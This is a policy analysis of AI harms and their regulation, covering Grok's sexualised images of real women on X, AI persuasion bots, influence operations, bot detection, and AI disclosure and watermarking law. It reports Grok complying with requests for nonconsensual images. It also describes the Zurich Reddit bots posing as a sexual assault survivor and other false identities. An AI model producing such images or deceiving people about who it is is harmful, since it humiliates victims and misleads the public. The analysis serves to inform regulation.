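The Reuters result suggests that much of the problem lay in Grok itself, since it complied with requests that X had stopped its public account from fulfilling. According to Vergnolle, internal documents indicate that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. A complaint against xAI alleges that the company failed to install "industry-standard guardrails". xAI also openly marketed a "spicy" mode for its video generator. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Grok complied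 because of trained behaviour (its post-training) or configuration (the lack of a filter in front of it). Nothing in the record suggests that the model's scale was the cause, and small, cheap nudify tools can do the same thing.

A stricter model would have refused these requests in public replies as well as private chats, leaving little for X to spread. But a permissive model in a private app would not have caused the same harm. Its user would have had to find a photograph, upload it, save the result and look for somewhere to post it. On X the photograph was already there, the request took a few words, and the result appeared where the woman in it and her followers could see it. Each reply probably also showed other users what Grok would do.

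X's ranking system may have added to this, though that is harder to establish. The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission has widened an older case about X's recommendations to include its switch to a Grok-based recommender system.

Nobody can sensibly attribute one share of the three million images to the model and another to the channel, because each increased the other's effect. One can only ask what changing either would do. Making the model refuse would have protected people both on X and in the standalone app. Removing Grok from public replies would have spared victims most of the exposure, but anyone could still have made the images in private.

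### What regulators had decided by late 2026

The UK acted first, when its online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom's researchers then used accounts on X to audit how X and Grok behaved (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. Its staff had also found pornography that users could reach without an age check, which X then fixed, but Ofcom said this had no direct connection with the Grok reports (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding on the Grok images.

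The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It covers both the development and deployment of Grok, so the regulator can examine the model itself as well as how X handles its output.

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January and had reached no decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. In a separate matter that did not concern Grok's images, the Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading verification ticks and advertising practices, as Euronews (2026) reported. It accepted X's proposals for correcting those breaches in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

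Some governments acted faster with blunter measures. In January, Malaysia blocked Grok for 12 days and Indonesia blocked it for about three weeks. In France the matter became a criminal investigation, and prosecutors suspect that Elon Musk encouraged the controversy to raise the value of X. Grok had produced the images within days, but almost a year later most regulators were still gathering evidence. Ofcom argues that a hurried decision may not survive a challenge. But a process that takes a year can at best deter the next company, so the duties that apply before a launch matter more.

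### Duties on platforms that carry AI output

The strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). A platform must also send the Commission a separate risk assessment before it launches any feature with a critical effect on its risks. One issue in the Commission's case is whether X did so for Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The duty to report arises when a platform decides to offer a model to its users, whatever the model's training compute or tested capability, so the same model could run for years elsewhere without any such report.

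The weakness is that platforms assess themselves first. X has published three annual risk reports, and none mentions Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included it because each of the three forms in which xAI offers Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. In one report, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread a "low risk item". The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaches, but so far it has had to discover what the reports left out after the damage was done.

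Shultz and colleagues object that the DSA's strongest duties fall on large platforms and miss the small sites where most sexual deepfakes are hosted, and that it applies only after a victim has found and reported the image. The DSA sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas newly enacted rules in the US and the UK require it within 48 hours. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result from a domain that authorities have seized, which would cut off the reach of a site that nobody can shut down.

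The EU has since added a rule about the tools to the AI Act, which applies from 2 December 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), companies may not put an AI system on the market for the purpose of making child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They also may not sell one without reasonable safety measures against such use, and deployers may not use a system for that purpose. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more provisions when it has not enforced those it has. She has a point about X, since the DSA already covered the launch. But the DSA would not reach a small nudifier app, and a duty to build in safety measures would apply to Grok wherever people use it.

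The UK's Online Safety Act places similar duties on services where users share content with one another. These services must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering the worst of it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

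### Standalone chatbots

Neither law was written for chatbots, and each applies to them through some other feature. Ofcom (2026) says the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Ofcom therefore could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images. It could only consider whether xAI had to check users' ages before showing them pornography. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* describes a case Ofcom opened on the same ground against Novi, which runs a companion chatbot.

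On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules, which will apply to it from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that its 159.1 million search users are only some of its EU users, and that most conversations don't necessarily involve a search. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not yet decided this.

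| Service | EU Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's public replies on X | Covered, as part of X | Covered, because users share the images |
| Standalone Grok | Covered as a related system of X, on Vergnolle's reading | Making images mostly outside; age checks for pornography |
| ChatGPT | Search covered from January 2027; ordinary chat unsettled | Answers that use web search covered; other private chat mostly outside |
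| Companion app with no search or sharing | No obvious category | Age checks only, if it can produce pornography |

Both laws in the table barely regulate a teenager's months of private conversation with a companion app, yet both regulate a single picture that Grok posts in public. This distinction is reasonable for illegal images, because publication multiplies the harm, but dependence and delusion arise through the private conversation itself.

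The UK government has begun to close its part of the gap, taking a power to do so in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation on how to use that power. The consultation opened on 8 December and closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations are to follow that year. The proposals would require more chatbot providers to assess and reduce the risk of their chatbots producing illegal content, whether or not users can share it. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Because the proposals concern illegal content, such as abuse images or encouragement to suicide, they would not apply to a chatbot that only flatters its users or draws them away from their friends.

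## Automated posting and platform rules on bots

Grok published each of its pictures on X at a user's request. Other automated accounts post without one, using software that finds posts to answer and publishes a language model's replies. No test of the model would reveal this difference in configuration.

### When nobody approves each message

Automated posting most obviously changes how many accounts one operator can run. If a worker needs a minute to read, correct and post each comment, they can post 480 in an eight-hour day, enough for 48 accounts at ten comments each. Without this work, the limit is how many accounts the operator can obtain and keep, which may be thousands.

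A worker with 48 accounts has little time to argue, but software can answer everyone who responds, at any hour, and adapt each reply to what that person just wrote. The UK experiments found that conversation persuades people more than a fixed message does, so these exchanges could matter more than the extra volume of posts.

The third change is in how a thread looks to its readers. One stranger's praise for a policy tells a reader very little, but twenty strangers who seem to have reached the same view separately look like evidence of what people think, even if one operator runs all twenty accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) calls this "synthetic consensus". It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's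 responses, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could also harass a journalist with what looks like spontaneous public anger.

### Evidence for and against large effects

The *Science* article is mostly a forecast, and it treats these harms as dependent on how platforms rank posts and earn money. The best-known earlier campaign, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, gives reason for doubt. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the cost and pace of human staff limited the operation, and that AI removes those limits. But extra output may only reach the same 1%, as Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about demand would suggest. A swarm would have to get into communities that the earlier trolls didn't reach. Adaptable accounts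 might manage that, but there is little evidence so far.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling the people involved. On the forum, which has almost 4 million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. According to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), language models drafted 16 replies to each selected post, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account published the winner.

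Replies based only on the post earned a delta 17% of the time, compared with 3% for human comments. When the models also received the poster's age, gender, politics and other details, inferred from old posts, the rate was 18%. As in the UK experiments, personal data made almost no difference. A model trained further on comments that had won deltas earned one only 9% of the time.

The gap between 17% and 3% overstates the models' advantage over a person who tries hard. The human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including careless ones, and 1–2% of users did at least as well as the models. The team also dropped posts that were later deleted, which cut its sample from 1,061 to 478. The Decoder counts 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, about 8%, presumably because that total includes follow-up replies. The forum also attracts people who have asked for an argument.

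Some of the persuasion may have come from lies. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots' false identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The experiment is also weaker evidence about automation than its reputation suggests, because a researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted. It did not test the effect of several accounts agreeing with one another. It does show that AI comments can pass as human in a busy forum, since the team reported that no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written them.

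The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It also said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Outsiders may therefore never see the full results.

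### The Russian and Iranian operations

Most influence operations that OpenAI caught before October 2026 rated a 1 or a 2 on its six-point impact scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two that rated higher, a Russian one at 5 and an Iranian one at 4.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the Russian operators secretly ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America, chiefly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They spread fake recordings, including one of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia, they released another in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, though these often drew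 few comments.

The Iranian operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that these got few likes, views or replies. This was the activity that most resembled a swarm, and it was the least successful. The other efforts depended on people. The centre's local staff wrote most of its material themselves, apparently unaware that they worked for Russians. Editors accepted the Iranian articles, and one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior.

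OpenAI sees only part of such operations. Operators have reason to exaggerate when they write to their superiors, and an official denial is evidence that a story spread but not that people believed it. Anyone who wants to automate everything can also run an open-weight model, which OpenAI would not see. Some of OpenAI's cases do involve automation. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. In its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a fake dating agency combined manual prompting with an automated chatbot, which the company called unusual. Renée DiResta, who writes about influence operations for Lawfare, argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that whether they change public opinion remains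 in doubt.

A swarm might not need human readers, however. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which repeats articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit. They infer that its main audience is the software that collects training text for language models. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) describes a commercial version, in which a brand poses as a satisfied customer on Reddit and waits for ChatGPT to repeat the recommendation.

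### What platforms can require

Platforms that allow automation can ask operators to register their software or label the account. In 2024, Mastodon's rules required operators to tick a box identifying an account as a bot and to name its owner, while X allowed bots but banned any that bypassed its API. Some laws also require bots to identify themselves. An operator who poses as a thousand voters will not label the accounts, but a labelling rule still helps because the platform can remove an unlabelled bot without proving that anything it posted was false.

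Charging for access makes it expensive to run large numbers of accounts. In October 2023 X began a trial in New Zealand and the Philippines in which new users had to verify a phone number and pay $1 a year before they could post, like or reply. X had published no results when *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the scheme. A fake X account sold for about 1.3 euro cents in late 2025, so a thousand of them cost about €13, and the fee would add $1,000 a year. That would hurt a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message, but a government could easily afford it. Radivojevic and colleagues point out that the fee would also shut out some people in poor countries.

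Rate limits cap how much one account can do in an hour or a day. They stop a single account from flooding a forum, but an operator can get around them by using more accounts. With a limit of 50 comments a day, posting 5,000 comments in a day takes 100 accounts, which cost €1.30 in total at €0.013 each. Rate limits therefore do little against such operators unless something else makes accounts scarce.

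Detection software has generally looked for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, for example by posting the same text at the same moment. Language models weaken that signal because they can vary the wording and timing. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for subtler signs of coordination, with outside audits. Platforms can look for coordination without having to judge whether a post is true.

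Platforms can delete the fake accounts they find, but those accounts' likes, followers and comments may remain. Platforms can also require proof that a person controls an account before letting it post.

### Tests of enforcement

Radivojevic and colleagues tested how easily a bot could operate on X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn. They opened the accounts by hand, used software to log in and publish AI-generated content, and checked for any reaction until the end of July 2024. They were able to post on all eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a fourth survived, and Threads once asked for a phone number. Mastodon's moderators did not act against an account that broke the labelling rule.

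The paper concludes that every platform failed to detect the bots, which is unfair to Meta, given its six suspensions. The test was also very mild, for ethical reasons. Most posts contained little more than the word "test", and the bots never interacted with anyone. On Reddit they posted only in a forum the team had created, which broke no rule. The study shows that a single bot that interacts with no one could stay on these platforms, but it is weak evidence about large numbers of bots that do interact with users.

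A larger and newer test comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) used 28 fake accounts to publish 126 non-political posts on seven platforms between September and November 2025. They then bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten commercial sellers, and traced the purchases to 30,011 fake accounts. They put the cost at €252, although in their summary they give the same figure for a separate test of adverts.

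| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought activity remaining after four weeks | Price of one fake account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 71.5 |
| X | 82% | 43% | 1.3 |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 6.7 |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | 11.6 |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 8.6 |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 0.8 |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% | 7.2 |

In 2025 the platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024 and about 20% in 2021. Excluding the Russian network VKontakte, the 2025 average is about 43%, which is still a large improvement.

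Platforms did not always remove bought activity when they deleted the accounts behind it. VKontakte deleted nearly all of the accounts but left 70% of the activity in place, and Bluesky deleted more than half but left all of the activity. A post can therefore keep its false popularity after the accounts that created it are gone, and a regulator that counts only deleted accounts would miss this.

Reporting fake accounts accomplished little. Five days after the team reported a sample, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them, and X had removed 2.5%. That figure probably makes X's enforcement look worse than it was, since X had already deleted most of the fake accounts by then and the remaining ones were presumably the hardest to spot. TikTok removed the fake activity from a sample of posts that the team sent it directly, but not from the other posts.

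Most of the bought accounts were crude amplifiers of the kind usually used to promote things like cryptocurrency scams. Platforms would probably do worse against accounts that hold conversations. The team also built a system that wrote posts, made pictures and videos, and published them on all the platforms without human involvement after setup. Ten euros paid for thousands of images or hundreds of videos.

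### False positives

The same study includes an analysis by Cyabra, which has its own software for identifying fake accounts. Cyabra finds that newer fake accounts comment under posts by journalists and influencers, where real people will see them, instead of mostly promoting one another. In discussions of Russia's drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, Cyabra classed 22% of 3,622 profiles as inauthentic. Its own analysts checked the results, but outsiders cannot tell how many of those profiles belonged to real people.

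On a large platform, even a bot detector with a low error rate can wrongly flag many people. Suppose a network has 100 million accounts, of which 1 million are bots, and its detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 1% of real people. It would flag 900,000 bots and 990,000 people. Deleting every flagged account would remove more people than bots, even though the detector classifies about 99% of accounts correctly.

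Real political movements make swarms harder to detect, because people who care about the same event post similar things at the same time. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that these bursts of posts are hard to tell from a swarm, and that a swarm could learn to imitate them. Opponents can also accuse a real person of being a bot to discredit her. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for correcting errors. They also propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let each user hide them. Wrongly labeling a post does less damage than deleting it, although a swarm could try to corrupt the system with false reports.

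A platform can also challenge a suspicious account before punishing it. Reddit asks accounts to prove that a person runs them only when it already suspects a bot. Novaknown criticises this policy as too weak, and it does depend entirely on how accurately Reddit identifies likely bots. But in the example above, 990,000 people would spend a few minutes on a challenge instead of losing their accounts. That seems reasonable if the check is easy to pass and doesn't reveal who they are.

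### Proof of personhood and anonymity

Proof-of-personhood schemes aim to verify that a real person is behind each account and, ideally, that nobody has more than one or a few. Platforms could use identity documents, biometric scans or cryptographic credentials. A strict limit of one account per person would make it harder to run bots in large numbers, because an operator who wanted a thousand accounts would have to borrow, buy or steal them from a thousand people.

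Schroeder and colleagues support stronger account verification but list serious problems. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric data raises privacy risks, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Rules that require real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who depend on anonymity. They propose "verified-yet-anonymous" posting, in which a platform learns that an account has passed a check but not whose it is, with periodic rechecks to limit hijacking. This would protect a dissident from the platform and from anyone who obtains its records, but she would still have to trust whoever did the original check, which may be too much to expect where the government issues the credentials.

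Proof that a person owns an account also does not show that she writes its posts. The Zurich researchers and the Russian centre's employees were real people who could have passed a check themselves. The Iranian operators reached their readers through editors, who would not be checking social media credentials. Proof of personhood limits how many accounts an operator can run, but it would have done little against the successful parts of either operation.

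### Whether platforms want to remove bots

Platforms earn money from activity, and fake accounts add to that activity. Schroeder and colleagues argue that market pressure won't correct this incentive, because users often can't tell a convincing bot from a person and so can't leave in protest. Radivojevic and colleagues suspect that platforms hesitate to enforce their rules strictly because they want to show advertisers growing user numbers.

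Platforms also have an incentive to remove bots, because people may leave and advertisers may stop paying if feeds fill with them. Reddit made $847 million of its $895 million quarterly revenue from advertising, according to Novaknown, so it has a direct interest in its reputation for human conversation. In July 2026 it was preventing more than 23 million views of spam a day, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026), and cancelling nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026). These figures cover only what Reddit caught. Finding out what it missed requires a test like the one in Riga, in which researchers know from the start which accounts are fake.

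The rise in removals from 13% to 50% in a year suggests that platforms can do much more when they choose to, though the Riga study can't establish why removals rose. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to publish audited figures on bot traffic and to exclude fake engagement from rankings and revenue sharing. They would enforce these duties by removing offenders from advertising markets or app stores, but they warn that governments could use such powers selectively against platforms they dislike. That risk is a good reason to tie penalties to repeated purchases by independent testers, which are harder to manipulate for political ends than an official's judgement about which accounts look suspicious.

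Governments could also pursue the sellers. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which helped with the study, found that one seller, apparently based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in cryptocurrency since September 2023. But the unit could reliably trace only four of the team's ten payments, because the other six passed through services that pool many customers' money.

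## Disclosure and labelling law

Some platforms require automated accounts to carry a label, and lawmakers have extended the idea to chatbots, pictures and articles. Their rules rely on three tools. The first is a notice to people that they are talking to an AI. The second is a visible label on content that AI made or altered. The third is a machine-readable mark that lets software detect such content, either through metadata (a record stored with the file) or a watermark (a pattern hidden in the content itself).

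The EU requires all three in Article 50 of its AI Act. The article, as published on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, applies to AI systems whatever the scale of the model inside them, and it gives some duties to providers and others to deployers. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a provider as whoever puts an AI system on the market under its own name, so a start-up that builds a companion app on another company's API is a provider. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system professionally, such as an advertising agency that makes images with one.

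The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but leaving Article 50 almost on schedule. Only generators on the market before 2 August 2026 got more time, until 2 December, to add machine-readable marks.

| Duty | Who must act | From when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice | Provider of a chatbot, voice assistant or agent | 2 August 2026 | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
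| EU visible label | Professional users who publish deepfakes or certain texts | 2 August 2026 | Mostly national authorities |
| EU machine-readable mark | Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | National authorities or the AI Office |
| China notice | Provider of a companion service | 15 July 2026 | Internet regulator and other agencies |
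| China label and mark | Generators, platforms and the users who post | 1 September 2025 | Internet regulator and other agencies; app stores check before listing |
| US state notice | Operators of companion chatbots | Now in New York, California and Hawaii; 2027 in nine more states | Mostly state attorneys general; in California users can also sue |

### Notices

The oldest US law of this kind is California's bot law, in force since July 2019. It forbids anyone to use a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, automatic. The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit would probably have fallen outside the law, because a researcher reviewed every comment and the accounts were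 neither selling anything nor seeking votes. The law puts no duty on platforms, so officials have to find the operator themselves.

Article 50 has no test of intent. A provider must design its system so that people learn from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) summarises the Commission's guidelines, which interpret that exception narrowly. A coding assistant for professional programmers can rely on it, but a chatbot that children or elderly people might use must meet a stricter standard. Providers can't satisfy the disclosure requirement with a sentence in the terms and conditions or a vague statement such as "this system uses LLMs". An AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. This last rule would cover a campaign's automated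 accounts, but it would only be effective if the campaign complied.

In the US, companion chatbots have drawn the most legislation. Twelve states have passed laws on them, all requiring a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Some require the notice only at the start, while others require repeated or constant notices in long conversations, and several are stricter when the user is a minor. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. California requires a reminder every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest a break. Washington's law will forbid chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, whereas several other states forbid this only with minors.

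The laws also differ in which products they cover. Most cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over time. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader wording that covers any bot that simulates human conversation. In those states the notice requirement could apply to general assistants as well as companion apps, though there are exceptions for business tools and narrow functions.

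China's companion rules combine a general notice with reminders for people who seem to be in trouble. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the trigger as signs of excessive dependence or addiction. The provider must then show pop-ups stating that the content is AI-generated and, after every two consecutive hours of use, display how long the person has been using the service. This targets reminders better than a timer for everyone, but it assumes that the provider can recognise dependence and is willing to flag it. Fines for serious violations run from about $1,500 to $15,000, and up to $30,000 if someone comes to harm, whereas a breach of the EU's notice duty can bring a fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

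### Visible labels

The EU AI Act's labelling duty covers deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" to include what could plausibly exist, so an AI-generated actor counts even if no such person exists, but a dragon does not. Content can be a deepfake whether or not its publisher intends to deceive. Works that are obviously artistic or satirical need only a discreet disclosure that doesn't spoil them.

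The duty to label deepfakes applies only to professional use. A private person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media falls outside the Act, unless they regularly earn money that way. So a teenager who fakes a video of a classmate has no duty to label it. The provider of the tool still has to mark the file, but a viewer would need software to detect the mark.

AI-generated text needs a label if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics or health, unless a competent person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception is a sensible concession to newspapers, but a propagandist might use it to avoid the label. If the Iranian operators whom OpenAI caught had placed their articles with European outlets, an article would have needed no label once an editor had checked and accepted it. If an editor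 had published one unlabelled without checking it, the editor would have been the one breaking the law. A chatbot's reply to one user doesn't count as published, so a persuasive conversation requires only the opening notice.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) place more duties on platforms. AI providers must add visible labels and write a record into the metadata that includes their name or code. Platforms must then check the metadata of uploaded files. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-made, the platform labels it AI-made. If there is no such record but the user declares the content AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If the platform finds only traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-made.

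The Chinese rules leave some room to avoid labels. A user can ask a generator for an unlabelled file by accepting responsibility for labelling it, and the generator must log the request for at least six months. The log makes the user traceable but doesn't warn anyone who sees the content. Platforms don't have to detect AI content that arrives without a record or declaration, which the regulator's Yu Yonghe attributes to cost in an article in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The regulator also worked to keep labels short. Text can carry a small "AI" in the corner, and audio can carry the same letters in Morse code.

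### Machine-readable marks

Article 50 requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) accepts that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for most content. Companies that sign the Code therefore use two layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Signed metadata is easy to read and hard to forge, but taking a screenshot removes it. A watermark is harder to separate from the content.

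Labelling rules are weakest for text. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so marking it depends entirely on a watermark, and the Code exempts passages of up to 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most social media replies are shorter than that, so an operator could run thousands of automated accounts on a fully compliant model and post only unmarked comments. Anyone running an open-weight model can also switch off a watermark that the software adds as it generates text.

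The Code also requires signatories to offer a tool that detects their marks, in principle free of charge. By 2 February 2027 these tools must work together, so that a journalist with a suspicious picture doesn't have to try each company's detector in turn. For longer plain text, where detection is less reliable, companies may restrict the tool to verified experts.

Until recognised benchmarks exist, compliance checks rest largely on the companies' own evidence, and signatories can rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities may review. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed the Code by 18 November 2026, with 103 signing the section on marks and 219 the section on labels. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the section on marks. xAI and the image generator Midjourney are not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but a company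 that does not sign must show by other means that it complies and can expect more questions.

The AI Office supervises a system when one company makes both the model and the product, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. It therefore supervises ChatGPT and Grok, and it can enter premises and order access to a system. National authorities supervise companion apps built on another company's model, so enforcement against the small products that may do the most harm will depend on the budgets of 27 countries.

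### How much content carries a label

Before the EU's duties applied, most image generators did not meet them. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used generators and found adequate watermarking in 38% and deepfake labels in 18%. These figures are a baseline for judging the law, since the marking duty took full effect only this month.

Yu reports figures from China's regulator showing that, four months after the country's rules took effect, major generators had labelled more than 150 billion items and supplied over a billion files with embedded labels. Major platforms had added prominent labels to more than 220 million items, or roughly one for every 700 labelled items and one for every four or five labelled files. These ratios don't measure compliance, because people keep most of what they generate to themselves. Measuring compliance would require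 uploading known AI content and counting the labels, as the researchers in Riga did with fake accounts.

Yu also cites a survey in which 76.4% of internet users had noticed more labels a month after the rules began, and 60% thought the labels alerted them effectively. He gives no measurement to support his claim that the rules have left less space for false information. Users can notice a label and find it useful but still believe the content.

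### Whether a label weakens a message

The most direct test of whether AI labels make messages less persuasive is Gallegos and colleagues (2025), *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In the study, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Participants were randomly told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about its author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. In the two labelled groups, 94.6% of people believed the label, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

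With about 530 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of a point or two. But it rules out the possibility that the label removes most of the effect, which labels would need to do for anyone to rely on them against AI propaganda.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* summarizes earlier studies with mixed results. In one, people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than the same arguments labelled as human-written, especially when the supposed human author was an expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages more when the label named an AI instead of a body such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A third found that people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to follow or share its advice.

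Some of this conflict arises because the studies measured and compared different things. People's opinion of a source can fall while the message persuades them just as much, as in the third study. A message labelled as AI-generated may also persuade less than one attributed to a trusted expert, but no less than one with no named author. The second comparison is the relevant one for a disclosure law, which adds "AI-generated" to a message that would otherwise have had no stated author or a vague one. Gallegos and colleagues found no penalty from the label in that case.

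The result also fits the UK experiments, which linked chatbots' persuasiveness to the number of checkable claims they make, since a label leaves those claims in place. A reader who learns that a machine collected seven statistics about rent control has little reason to change her mind back unless she checks them. Labelling is therefore the wrong tool for a legislator who wants fewer people persuaded, but this needn't count as a failure of the law. In its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the European Commission gives the aims as informed decisions, trust that people can adjust to the source, and less deception. People who believe the label and still find the argument good have made an informed decision.

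Disclosure should matter more when the deception is about the speaker. A notice would have exposed the Zurich bots' false identities, and a swarm of accounts each labelled "automated" would no longer look like a crowd of citizens. But the operators of such accounts have the strongest reason to break the rule. Labels do not prevent the harm of fake sexual images, because a woman can be humiliated by a fake nude even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

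### Content without a label

A missing label can also mislead. Suppose 40 of 100 pictures in a feed are AI-made and 24 of those are labelled. A viewer who assumes that every AI-made picture is labelled will trust the other 76, although 16 of them, about one in five, are AI-made.

There is evidence that people reason this way about fact-checks. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, put warnings on some false headlines and found that people then rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than when no headline had a warning. Marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect. The closest equivalent to this marking for AI would be proof of origin, such as a camera that signs its photographs, so that people need not take a missing AI label as a sign of authenticity. It is unclear whether AI labels produce an effect of the same size, since an AI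 label does not indicate whether content is true.

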